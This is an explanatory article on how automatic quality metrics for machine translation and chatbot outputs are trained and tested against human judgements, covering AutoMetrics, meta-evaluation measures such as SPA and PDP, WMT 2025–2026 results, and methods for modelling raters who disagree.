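Pairwise training doesn't give a metric an absolute scale, because it only compares outputs that answer the same prompt or translate the same text. If a metric added two points to every translation of one sentence and subtracted two from every translation of another, its pairwise loss wouldn't change. These shifts don't affect a comparison between systems that all translate the same sentences, because they cancel out. But a publisher who wants to send all translations below a certain score to an editor needs scores that mean the same thing for every sentence. The Arena model has the same limitation.

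ReMedy's final score for a translation, between 0 and 1, depends on the other translations in the batch. ReMedy uses the sigmoid function σ to rescale each raw score s to σ(s/τ), choosing τ to spread the batch's scores as evenly as possible. In Tan and Monz's examples, τ was 1.8 for a batch of mostly good translations and 0.7 for a more mixed one. A translation with a raw score of 1.875 would get 0.74 in the first batch and 0.94 in the second.

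A metric trained by regression learns the level of the scores, but it also learns errors in the ratings. Random errors increase the amount of data the metric needs, but they partly cancel out over many examples, while consistent biases remain. If the people who rated Czech translations were all ten points harsher than the people who rated German ones, a metric trained on their raw scores would learn to mark Czech translations down by ten points. More ratings from the same people would reinforce the mistake. Pairwise training would avoid it when both translations in a pair are Czech, because the ten points cancel out.

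## Can a metric be built from fewer than a hundred judgements?

Training a network on human judgements usually takes thousands of them, but a team with a new product may have only a few dozen thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks, with no reasons attached. A language model can generate criteria for a good travel plan or product description, then score outputs on each one. The team then needs human judgements only to decide which criteria count and by how much. AutoMetrics, which Ryan and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, automates this approach.

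### The four steps of AutoMetrics

In the first step, a language model compares outputs that people rated highly with outputs they rated poorly, and proposes criteria that distinguish the two groups. For product descriptions, these included a strong call to action and good use of customer reviews. Each criterion becomes an LLM judge that scores outputs on that criterion alone. By default, AutoMetrics creates ten simple judges of this kind, five more with a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, one whose prompt contains rated examples, and one whose prompt an optimiser tunes on the ratings.

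The second step adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics, including BLEU and several reward models. Every metric has a card describing its purpose and known weaknesses. A search program shortlists the cards that suit the task, and a language model makes the final choice. In total, about 30 generated and existing metrics go on to the third step, which gives each a weight and keeps the best five.

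The fourth step produces a report for the user that lists the weights and each metric's correlation with the human ratings. The report includes a warning if a correlation could easily be due to chance.

### Finding the weights

Ordinary linear regression fails in the third step. With 30 metrics and 20 ratings, there are more weights to fit than ratings, so infinitely many sets of weights can reproduce all 20 ratings exactly. This would usually be true even if the metrics were random numbers, and the data can't show which set would predict the next rating.

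AutoMetrics uses partial least squares (PLS) instead. Let X be the table of metric scores, with a row for each output and a z-normalised column for each metric, and let y be the human ratings. PLS chooses the weights w that maximise the squared covariance between the combined score Xw and the ratings, with the length of w fixed at 1:

w* = argmax cov(Xw, y)², where ‖w‖ = 1

If cⱼ is metric j's own covariance with the ratings, then cov(Xw, y) is the sum of the products wⱼcⱼ. This sum is largest when w points in the same direction as c, so

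wⱼ = cⱼ / √(c₁² + c₂² + …)

Apart from the shared denominator, each weight depends only on how well that one metric tracks the ratings, so the PLS weights can be computed for any number of metrics. A final factor, β = tᵀy / tᵀt with t = Xw*, converts the combined score into a predicted rating.

Suppose three metrics score travel plans for feasibility, pacing and lodging, and their correlations with people's ratings are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If the metric scores and the ratings are all z-normalised, these correlations are also the covariances. Dividing each one by √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7 gives weights of 0.86, 0.43 and 0.29. If feasibility and pacing have a correlation of 0.8 and lodging is uncorrelated with both, the combined score has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.86 × 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 1.59, and the regression slope β is 0.7 / 1.59 ≈ 0.44. A plan that is one standard deviation above average for feasibility,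 average for pacing and one standard deviation below average for lodging has a combined score of 0.86 − 0.29 = 0.57. Its predicted rating is therefore 0.44 × 0.57 ≈ 0.25 standard deviations above average.

Ordinary regression would give these metrics weights of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2, so it would mark plans down for good pacing even though people gave well-paced plans higher ratings. With 50 ratings, the correlation of 0.3 between pacing and the ratings has a standard error of about 0.13. If it had been 0.48, the weight for pacing would have changed from −0.5 to zero in ordinary regression, but only from 0.19 to 0.28 in PLS (after multiplying by β).

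The drawback of this stability is that PLS counts overlapping metrics twice. In one travel-planning run, two of the five selected metrics were "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences", with coefficients of 0.196 and 0.193.

AutoMetrics runs PLS once on all the candidates, keeps the five with the largest weights, and runs it again on those five. It then drops any generated metric with a negative weight, because its judge was supposed to give better outputs higher scores. Existing metrics can keep negative weights, since a measure of length, for example, may reasonably lower a conciseness score.

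### Agreement with human ratings

Ryan and colleagues tested AutoMetrics on five tasks with two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B. One baseline, *MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024), combines existing metrics without generating new ones. Another, DnA-Eval, has a language model choose three criteria and their weights without human ratings. The plain LLM judge received the human raters' instructions where these were available. The table shows Kendall's tau with human judgements.

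| Method | Simplified sentences | Chatbot answers | Product descriptions | Code edits | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| MetaMetrics | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Fine-tuned small model | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o-mini: LLM judge | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o-mini: DnA-Eval | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.185 |
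| GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
| Qwen3-32B: LLM judge | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-32B: DnA-Eval | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics did better than every baseline that used the same model or no model. Some leads were tiny, such as 0.342 against 0.334 for chatbot answers. The clearest gain was for product descriptions. The paper reports a 33.4% improvement over the LLM judge there, but the figures in its table, 0.382 and 0.272, give 40%.

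With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics failed on travel plans, where its tau of −0.034 is no better than random ordering. That dataset has only 72 plans, 37 of them for training, and the margin of error across five runs was 0.17. Even the successes are modest. For code edits, the tau of 0.145 means AutoMetrics ordered about 57% of pairs correctly, ignoring ties. Both language models are now well behind the best ones, so AutoMetrics' lead over a plain judge could be different today.

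### How many judgements it needs

To see how much data AutoMetrics needs, the researchers varied the number of training ratings from 5 to 160 for simplified sentences and from 5 to 640 for chatbot answers and code edits. In all three tasks, agreement with people levelled off at about 80 ratings. Extra ratings mainly help AutoMetrics choose and weight its candidate metrics, so once the weights are roughly right, the quality of those candidates probably limits agreement.

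Adding a bank of existing metrics to the generated ones improved results on the large datasets but worsened them on the small ones. In development tests on travel plans, generated metrics alone reached a tau of 0.433, and adding the bank reduced it to 0.329. For product descriptions, with 57 training examples, tau fell from 0.503 to 0.474. For chatbot answers, it rose from 0.308 to 0.387.

Ryan and colleagues suspect that existing metrics correlate with the ratings by chance when there are few ratings, and simple arithmetic supports this. With 37 ratings, a useless metric's correlation has a standard error of about 0.17, so the strongest of 30 independent useless metrics would typically show a correlation of about 0.38, positive or negative. That is stronger than the correlation of many useful metrics. With 80 ratings, it would be about 0.26. AutoMetrics therefore uses only generated metrics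 by default when it has fewer than 80 ratings.

Combining metrics didn't always help either. For chatbot answers, the best single metric scored 0.393 in development tests and a combination of five scored 0.387. For travel plans, the scores were 0.356 and 0.329.

The figure of 80 also leaves out judgements that other people collected earlier. In one run on chatbot answers, two of the five selected metrics were reward models, one of which had been trained on a public collection of about 80,000 preferences. Winata and colleagues list HelpSteer2, the dataset used for the chatbot task, among the sources of a version of that collection, so the reward model may have been trained on some of the ratings later used to test it.

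### Making outputs worse on purpose

Agreement with ratings doesn't show whether a metric would notice a new fault, so Ryan and colleagues also altered outputs and scored them again. Metric sensitivity is the share of cases in which a worsened output gets a lower score than the original:

Sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1[s(worse) < s(original)]

The bracket counts as 1 when the score falls and 0 otherwise. Stability measures how little scores change when an edit, such as rephrasing or reordering, should leave quality the same:

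Stability = 1 − (1/N) Σ |s(original) − s(same)|

Suppose three outputs score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. If their worsened versions score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, two of the three scores fell, so sensitivity is 0.67. If reworded versions of the originals score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the average absolute change is 0.1, so stability is 0.9. We need both measures because a metric that gives every output 0.5 is perfectly stable but never detects a worse output.

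On simplified sentences, chatbot answers and travel plans, AutoMetrics scored the worsened output lower in 81.0% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% expected from random scores. It was also more stable than random scores on all three datasets.

However, a language model both invented and applied the strategies for making outputs worse. It may have produced faults that another language model can easily spot, while real systems fail in other ways. To check this, a colleague from outside the project rated 150 simplified sentences, some of them altered. By these ratings, sensitivity was 0.83, so about one in six of the "worse" versions didn't look worse to this person, and stability was 0.80. The test also counts a tiny drop the same as a large one, so it gives little evidence of whether the size of the drop matches human judgement.

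### Improving an airline agent

A metric that ranks outputs moderately well might still be good enough to improve a system. Ryan and colleagues tested this on an AI agent that handles airline customers' requests in τ-bench, a test environment with simulated customers. τ-bench can check automatically whether the agent succeeded. They used 25 of its 50 airline tasks for training and the other 25 for testing.

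The agent attempted each training task eight times, and AutoMetrics learned from the 200 results. It selected five metrics and dropped two because their weights were negative. The remaining three measured whether the agent applied membership benefits correctly, passed cases to a human when it should, and followed airline policy. An optimiser then rewrote the agent's instructions, using the learned metric in one version of the experiment and the true result in the other.

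Before the practice attempts, the agent completed 60% of the test tasks on average. After 2,000 attempts, it completed 68% with the true reward and 72% with the learned metric, averaged over five trials. The improvement from 60% to 72% was statistically significant.

With 25 test tasks, though, each task accounts for four percentage points. The learned metric leads the true reward by one task and the original agent by three. The five trials reused the same tasks, so they measure how much results vary from run to run, but not how much they would vary with other customers' requests. If the tasks are a random sample of such requests, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

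The experiment suggests that a rough metric can guide improvement, since this one had a tau of only 0.25 with the true results. It can't show that the metric is as good as the true reward, or that it could be optimised for longer without reward hacking. It also used 200 automatic results instead of fewer than a hundred human judgements.

### When does learning a combination help?

MetaMetrics did badly in the comparison above, but it is meant for tasks with suitable existing metrics and plenty of ratings. It learns how to combine those metrics in one of two ways. Bayesian optimisation tries a set of weights, measures how well the weighted combination agrees with human ratings, and uses the results so far to choose the next set. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so the effect of one metric can depend on the value of another.

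In summarisation, the best single metric, a GPT-4 judge, had an average tau of 0.422, and the best combination reached 0.447. In translation, the combinations added nothing. On WMT's 2023 data, XGBoost had an overall correlation of 0.825 with human scores and Bayesian optimisation 0.819, while equal weights gave 0.824 and a simpler weighted average 0.827. Learned weights seem to be most useful when the metrics being combined differ widely in quality. The best translation metrics were already good and similar to one another, so weighting them differently made little difference.

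In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined scores from ten LLM judges, each with a rubric for a quality such as truthfulness or clarity. On 2,000 chatbot answers, the plain average of the judges' scores explained 49.8% of the variation in ratings. Linear regression on a simple baseline explained 54.4%, an additive model 57.5% and a small neural network 57.8%, so more than half of the gain over the plain average came from adjusting the scale.

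A language model, not people, supplied these ratings. It played 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive, and one of them, chosen at random, rated each answer. When the target was the average of all 14, the additive model explained 69.5% of the variance. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because language models are being used to predict a language model's simulation of human opinion. If the judges and the simulated raters made the same mistake, it would count as a success.

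Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of model judges can add. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the votes of 32 models with those of large human crowds on three language tasks. The panel's vote shares matched the crowd's about as closely as those of two to four randomly chosen people would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge did better than the whole panel. AutoMetrics runs all its generated criteria on the same language model, so a blind spot in that model may affect all of them, and no choice of weights can fully correct that.

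Some recent methods use no human judgements. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) estimates each judge's reliability from the judges' ratings alone. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) uses a language model to compare the importance of criteria in pairs, which improved agreement with preferences by up to 5.79% over equal weights. These methods can beat a plain average, but without human ratings they can't distinguish the right answer from an error that most judges share.

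### Changing the underlying model

Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one language model perform worse when another model runs them. A metric's weights reflect how the first model's scores relate to people's ratings, and AutoMetrics also tunes some prompts to that model. The researchers recommend running AutoMetrics again when a better model comes out.

A newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no significant change in accuracy in any of nine comparisons between successive releases of MiniMax, a Chinese language model. No single judge was best on all four datasets.

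Refitting takes little work if the team has kept its 80 or so ratings. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) offers a lighter remedy, a statistical correction fitted to a few human annotations, which improved on the LLM judges' raw scores on every dataset tested. Ryan and colleagues warn that the metric generalises only as far as its data, so old ratings are less useful once the product or its users have changed. They also recommend that experts check the selected criteria for accidental correlations that the automatic filter missed, but they haven't yet formally studied how well developers do this.

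## How do we test whether a metric agrees with people?

Researchers test a metric by running it on outputs that people have already judged and measuring how closely the two sets of scores agree. They call this meta-evaluation. The same metric can look nearly perfect on one measure of agreement and poor on another.

### Comparing whole systems

The traditional measure is Pearson's correlation. It is 1 when a plot of metric scores against human scores forms a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Suppose people and a metric have both scored four translation systems from 0 to 100:

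| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 84 |
| B | 80 | 88 |
| C | 78 | 86 |
| D | 30 | 40 |

The correlation is 0.99. Without system D it falls to −0.5, because the metric gives A, the best system, the lowest score of the remaining three. Almost any metric would give D a low score, and D is so far from the others that it largely determines the correlation. Mathur and colleagues demonstrated this sensitivity to outliers in 2020, according to *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026).

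Pairwise accuracy is the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as people do. The four systems make six pairs. The metric correctly ranks B above C and gets all three pairs that include D right, but it reverses A and B, and A and C. Its pairwise accuracy is 4/6, or 0.67. When there are no ties, pairwise accuracy is Kendall's tau rescaled as (τ + 1)/2.

*To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) introduced pairwise accuracy for translation systems. This is the share of system pairs for which the difference in metric scores has the same sign as the difference in human scores. Researchers can pool pairs from many languages this way. Pearson's correlation doesn't allow that, because a one-point gap on the same metric can mean different things in different languages.

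Pairwise accuracy treats every pair alike, though. A and B are only two points apart, and another group of raters might have reversed them. Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) therefore also compares how strong the evidence is. For each pair of systems, researchers randomly swap the two systems' scores on individual segments, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times. The share of repeats in which the first system's lead is at least as large as its real lead is a p-value. A value near 0 is strong evidence that the first system is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence that it is worse, and 0.5 means that the two are level. Researchers calculate one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's, and average over all pairs:

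SPA = average of (1 − |p_human − p_metric|)

Suppose the human scores for A and B give p = 0.30, a weak lead for A, and the metric's scores give p = 0.60, a weak lead for B. Pairwise accuracy counts this as an error, but SPA gives 0.70 for the pair. If the metric's scores had shown a strong lead for B, with p = 0.99, SPA would give 0.31.

Metrics often show a clear difference where human ratings don't. On WMT's 2025 data, Lavie and colleagues found that a BLEU lead of 0.87 points had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by BLEU's own scores. The lead had to reach 3.0 points for the human scores to have the same chance of differing significantly. For GPT-4.1 used as a metric, the corresponding leads were 1.5 and 6.1 points.

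### Comparing translations of the same text

At the segment level, researchers also have to decide which translations to compare. Suppose three systems translate a greeting and a poem:

| Text | System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | A | 95 | 91 |
| Greeting | B | 95 | 90 |
| Greeting | C | 85 | 86 |
| Poem | A | 60 | 58 |
| Poem | B | 40 | 60 |
| Poem | C | 50 | 55 |

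Pearson's correlation over all six translations is 0.95. But a rule that gives every translation of the greeting 90 and every translation of the poem 60 also has a correlation of 0.95. This rule only reflects that poems are harder to translate, so it can't help anyone choose among the poem's three translations. WMT therefore compares only translations of the same source text, which leaves three pairs for the greeting and three for the poem.

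Ties are the next difficulty. People gave systems A and B the same score for the greeting, while the metric gave them 91 and 90. Segment accuracy counts a pair as correct if the metric and the people agree on the order, or if both have a tie:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

The metric orders three pairs correctly (A over C and B over C for the greeting, and A over C for the poem), so its accuracy is 3/6. It misses the human tie because its scores differ by one point, a difference that may mean nothing. Tie calibration treats small score differences as ties. If differences of up to one point count as ties, the metric gets the tied pair right and its accuracy rises to 4/6. With a threshold of three points, A and C would also tie for the poem, and accuracy would fall back to 3/6. Tie calibration keeps the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. Comparisons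 between whole systems rarely need it because, as *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One* (2025) notes, averages over many translations are seldom equal.

Segment accuracy still ignores the size of a mistake. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, propose pairwise difference correlation, which they call Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP). They take the difference between the human scores and the difference between the metric's scores for every pair of translations of the same text, then calculate one Pearson correlation over all these differences. Each pair counts both ways round, so the differences average zero and the formula simplifies to

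PDP = Σ dₕdₘ / √(Σ dₕ² × Σ dₘ²)

Here dₕ is the human difference and dₘ is the metric's. For the greeting, the human differences are 0, 10 and 10, and the metric's are 1, 5 and 4. For the poem, the human differences are 20, 10 and −10, and the metric's are −2, 3 and 5. The products of the paired differences add up to 30, and the squares add up to 800 for the human differences and 80 for the metric's, so PDP is 30/√64,000, or 0.12. That is much lower than the accuracy of 0.67, because the metric gave its highest poem score to the translation that people liked least.

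PDP inherits Pearson's sensitivity to outliers. When Dilanni and Deutsch added artificial noise to human scores, PDP was robust to random errors spread over all the translations, but a single extreme score damaged it more than it did segment accuracy. They consider outliers the smaller problem, since researchers can find and clip extreme scores.

### Sentinel metrics

A metric may do well on a test by using shortcuts that nobody has thought of. To detect this, researchers include sentinel metrics, which are not given the information needed to judge a translation. SENTINEL-SRC receives only the source text, SENTINEL-REF only the reference, and SENTINEL-CAND only the translation. All three were trained on human scores from earlier WMT contests, so they can exploit patterns such as some texts being harder than others. If a sentinel does well, the test is probably too easy or measures the wrong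 thing.

Dilanni and Deutsch compared 26 metrics on WMT's 2024 English–German data. One of them, SENTINEL-SRC, gives every translation of a text the same score. It scored zero on PDP but came 13th on Pearson's correlation over all translations, with 0.262, ahead of YiSi-1 with 0.202.

SENTINEL-SRC also provides a baseline for segment accuracy. It scored 0.429 by calling every pair a tie, so about 43% of the pairs were tied in the human scores. BLEU scored 0.431, which on this test is hardly better than a metric that never distinguishes two translations.

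SENTINEL-CAND is harder to interpret because it came sixth on segment accuracy (0.517, ahead of COMET-22 with 0.482) but only 16th on PDP. Dilanni and Deutsch suspect that it detects clumsy language, which produces many small errors. To test whether the two measures treat small errors differently, they built an artificial metric for each MQM error category, counting only the errors that people had marked in that category. Segment accuracy tended to favour the categories with the most errors (a rank correlation of 0.66, against 0.40 for PDP), while PDP tended to favour those with the most serious errors (0.74, against 0.30 for segment accuracy).

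This supports PDP for users who mainly worry about serious mistakes. But ranking SENTINEL-CAND low doesn't prove that a test is better, because fluency is part of quality and a reader can partly judge quality from the translation alone.

### The WMT25 results

WMT's 2025 contest tested 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, most of which had about 20 translation systems. The metrics included older formulas, trained metrics, and 12 language models that the organisers prompted as judges. Software selected source texts it predicted would be hard to translate, and people scored only the half whose translations differed most. Raters used ESA for 14 language pairs and MQM for the other two.

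The table shows average results for the 14 pairs with references, using SPA for systems and accuracy with tie calibration for segments. TASER-Ref is the version of the o3-based metric that can use a reference.

| Metric | Systems | Segments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
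| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| SENTINEL-CAND | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| SENTINEL-SRC | 0.509 | 0.193 |

SENTINEL-CAND scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1 on segments and beat CometKiwi-22 on both measures, without access to the source text. Given these results, Lavie and colleagues are generous in writing that the sentinels ranked low throughout, as they should.

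Besides the harder texts and the longer, fewer segments, the organisers suggest that a wider variety of languages and translation quality may explain why the older formulas did so well. They didn't test these explanations separately, but they did check three other possibilities:

- Replacing SPA with plain pairwise accuracy changed no metric's score by more than 0.033. SPA did separate the metrics into 20 groups, compared with 10 for pairwise accuracy.
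- Leaving out translation systems whose developers may have tuned them on metrics reduced chrF's lead over COMET-22 from 0.080 to 0.016.
- The organisers compared languages with excellent references and languages with poor ones. With poor references, the agreement of YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and two similar metrics was between 0.14 and 0.16 lower, while many reference-free judges did better.

All three checks concern the ranking of systems, so they don't explain why the language models did so badly on segments. Ties may be part of the reason. SENTINEL-SRC's score of 0.193 implies that about 19% of the human pairs were tied. A metric that never tied and ordered translations at random would get half of the remaining 81% right, an accuracy of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored only 0.352, although it was in the second-best group for ranking systems.

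Frequent ties would explain a result worse than random ordering, which poor judgement alone is unlikely to produce. Language models often give round numbers, so two translations of different quality may both get 85. Tie calibration can turn small differences into ties, but it can't separate equal scores. Averages over many segments are rarely equal, which would explain why the same models did well at the system level.

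### What changed in WMT26

The 2026 contest changed both the measures and the way raters judged translations. Raters used contrastive ESA, with three translations on the screen at once. In the trial by Zouhar and colleagues, two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17.0 points on average with this method, compared with 20.0 when they judged one translation at a time. Raters also tended to score a translation lower when a stronger one was next to it, an effect that was very small but consistent.

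WMT (2026) listed 21 language pairs and asked teams with limited computing power to prioritise eight, including Czech–Vietnamese, English–Estonian and English–Northern Sámi. The organisers kept SPA for systems, but for segments they replaced accuracy with PDP, which they calculated by screen. If this means comparing translations that a rater saw together, the rater's general harshness cancels out of the differences between their scores.

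The organisers also added a task in which a metric must decide whether a segment is free of errors and ready to publish. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because if 80 of 100 segments contain errors, a program that rejects everything is right 80% of the time without finding any publishable segments. WMT therefore chose the Matthews correlation, which is Pearson's correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers. By convention, a program that always gives the same answer scores zero.

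*Hy-MT3* reproduces part of the organisers' results for score prediction, averaged over the eight priority pairs:

| Metric | Segments (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| bytepop_pro10, an ensemble | 0.733 | 0.918 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU, a variant of BLEU | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| xCOMET | 0.540 | 0.822 |
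| CometKiwi-22 | 0.426 | 0.724 |

LLM judges now lead at both the segment and system levels. Their advantage over chrF is much larger for segments (0.135) than for systems (0.034), and the Gemini and GPT judges achieved it without reference translations. These results are a better starting point for choosing a translation metric today than the 2025 reversal, in which chrF beat almost every language model on segments.

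The reason the order changed is less clear. The models were newer, the raters worked differently, the languages were different, and PDP replaced a measure that punishes tied scores. The references were also no longer written from scratch, which may have affected chrF. Running the 2025 judges on the 2026 data, or calculating PDP for the 2025 data, would show how much each change contributed. Scores from the two years aren't directly comparable, so chrF's rise from 0.554 to 0.601 on segments doesn't mean it improved.

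The organisers' 2026 findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to *WMT26*, Machine Translate's listing of the conference programme. This suggests that a good judge need not be expensive. The rows in *Hy-MT3* don't show which models the subtitle refers to, but they include the Tencent team's own method, TransRubric, which has Gemini 3.6 Flash check each translation against a list of requirements. It scored 0.744 for segments and 0.920 for systems. Its average is only 0.002 above that of the plain Gemini judge, and the team reports no significance test for the difference.

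### The human ceiling

A PDP of 0.736 is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do on the same test. If two groups of people score the same translations, researchers can treat the second group's scores as another metric and test them against the first group's. The result is the human ceiling, an estimate of how much agreement is possible.

WMT collected a second set of ESA scores in 2025, but it arrived too late for the full analysis. Lavie and colleagues used it for a narrower test of finding catastrophic translations, those that the first rater scored below 10 out of 100. Many were in the wrong language, dialect or script. The table gives F1, which combines the share of flagged translations that were catastrophic with the share of catastrophic translations that were flagged.

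| Translation from English into | Second human | Best metric |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% |

In Arabic, Serbian and Bhojpuri, where the wrong language, dialect or script was a serious problem, the second rater did much better than any metric. Even the 84% for Arabic is less impressive given that SENTINEL-SRC reached 76%, presumably because so many of the Arabic translations were catastrophic that flagging all of them worked fairly well. In Russian, the two raters hardly ever agreed on which translations were catastrophic, so we can learn little about a metric from a low score there.

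The best metrics beat the second rater in Icelandic and Russian, but they had an advantage because the organisers picked each metric's alarm threshold to give the best F1 on the same data. Even in a fair test, a metric can pass the human ceiling, because that ceiling is the level one more rater reaches and the true limit is higher. Suppose each person's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and each person's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true quality. The correlation between two people's scores is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A perfect metric would reach 0.8 against either person, so a metric that reached 0.70 would beat the second person and still be short of perfect.

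The measure of agreement also affects whether people appear to beat metrics. WMT's 2023 data contain three rounds of MQM annotation. When Dilanni and Deutsch tested the second and third rounds for English–German against the first, both sets of human scores ranked above every metric on PDP, but fifth and eighth on segment accuracy. Dilanni and Deutsch count this in PDP's favour because they assume that people judge translations better than metrics do. That assumption was reasonable for the metrics of 2023, but researchers can't use it to choose a measure and then use that measure to test whether newer metrics have overtaken people.

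Averaging several people's scores gives a better standard to test against. *Hy-MT3* compared TransRubric, this time run on two open models, with the ten professional annotators whose scores varied widely. Translation experts revised and averaged the annotators' scores, and the team checked how often TransRubric and each annotator ranked two translations of the same text as the averaged scores did. The annotators agreed with the averaged scores 54.7% of the time on average, and the best of them 61.3%. TransRubric agreed 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten, even though each annotator's own scores had contributed to the standard.

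## Whose judgement does the metric reproduce when people disagree?

Suppose half of a chatbot's users want short answers and half want long ones. They rate three answers to the same question from 0 to 100:

| Answer | Users who want short answers | Users who want long answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 90 | 20 | 55 |
| 300 words | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 500 words | 20 | 90 | 55 |

A metric trained by regression learns the average ratings, so it scores the 300-word answer highest, although that answer is nobody's first choice. A metric trained on pairwise votes learns to score all three answers the same, as if nobody cared about length, because every pair splits the votes 50 to 50. If the users who want short answers grew to 60%, they would win every vote, and the metric would score the short answer highest, although the other 40% like it least. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky objected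 to averaging because ten points may mean more to one rater than to another, but here the average misleads even if everyone uses the scale in the same way.

### A shared measure of similarity

These users disagree about which answer is best, but they may still agree about how different the answers are. Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, built a model on this idea. It describes each item by a list of features x and gives each person k an ideal point uₖ, which holds the features of the item that person would like most. People prefer whichever item is closer to their ideal point, according to the squared distance

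d² = (x − uₖ)ᵀ M (x − uₖ)

The matrix M is the same for everyone. It sets how much each feature counts and how the features interact. With two features and no interaction, the formula becomes

d² = m₁(x₁ − u₁)² + m₂(x₂ − u₂)²

Suppose the first feature is length in hundreds of words, with a weight of 1, and the second is technical detail on a scale from 0 to 5, with a weight of 4. Answer P has 300 words and a detail level of 2, and answer Q has 100 words and a detail level of 4. A user whose ideal is 100 words at level 2 chooses P, because the weighted squared distance is 4 to P and 16 to Q. With the same weights, a user whose ideal is 500 words at level 4 chooses Q, because the distance is 20 to P and 16 to Q.

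Sharing M reduces the number of answers needed from each person. With d features, an ideal point has d unknown numbers and M has D = d(d + 1)/2. One person must supply at least d + D answers, but K people can learn M together with an average of at least d + D/K answers each. For ten features, that is 65 answers from one person working alone, or about 11 each from 100 people. These minimums assume that every answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is. Real choices show only which item is closer, and people sometimes choose inconsistently, so a real study needs more answers. Canal and colleagues proved that pooling still reduces the number needed from each person.

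They tested the model on 48 people's preferences among 37 colours. Each person had judged every pair in both orders, making 1,332 comparisons. The three features came from CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours the same distance apart look equally different. CIELAB's own distances predicted which colours people preferred much less accurately than learning M from the votes did. The learned M gave most of the weight to lightness.

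The shared M did slightly better than a separate M for each person when each person made fewer than about 20 comparisons. With more comparisons, the separate versions did better. With only three features, sharing M saves few questions, since one person alone needs a minimum of only nine answers. The result also suggests that people weigh the features of colour slightly differently, so pooling their answers reduces the number of questions but loses some accuracy.

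*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes PAL, a later framework that applies ideal points to reward models. PAL learns one shared map of preferences and a separate reward function for each person or group. According to the paper, methods that allow for different types of people may need a record of who cast each vote, which datasets often lack.

### Imitating one rater at a time

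An LLM judge can also try to imitate a particular person from a few examples. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared two chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose either reply or "neutral". It then put one to eight of a person's earlier judgements into the prompt and asked a language model to predict that person's next ones. Some versions added the annotator's spoken explanations or a log of clicks and reading times.

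| Accuracy | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| LLM judge without examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| PersonaJudge, average of all versions | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| PersonaJudge, recommended version | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The average gains were small, at 2.8 and 1.4 points. The recommended version used eight examples with spoken explanations and ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. It gained 9.9 and 5.8 points over the same model without examples. The click logs usually made predictions worse. Examples from the person being predicted worked better than examples from somebody else, by 2.8 points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness, so the model learned something about individuals.

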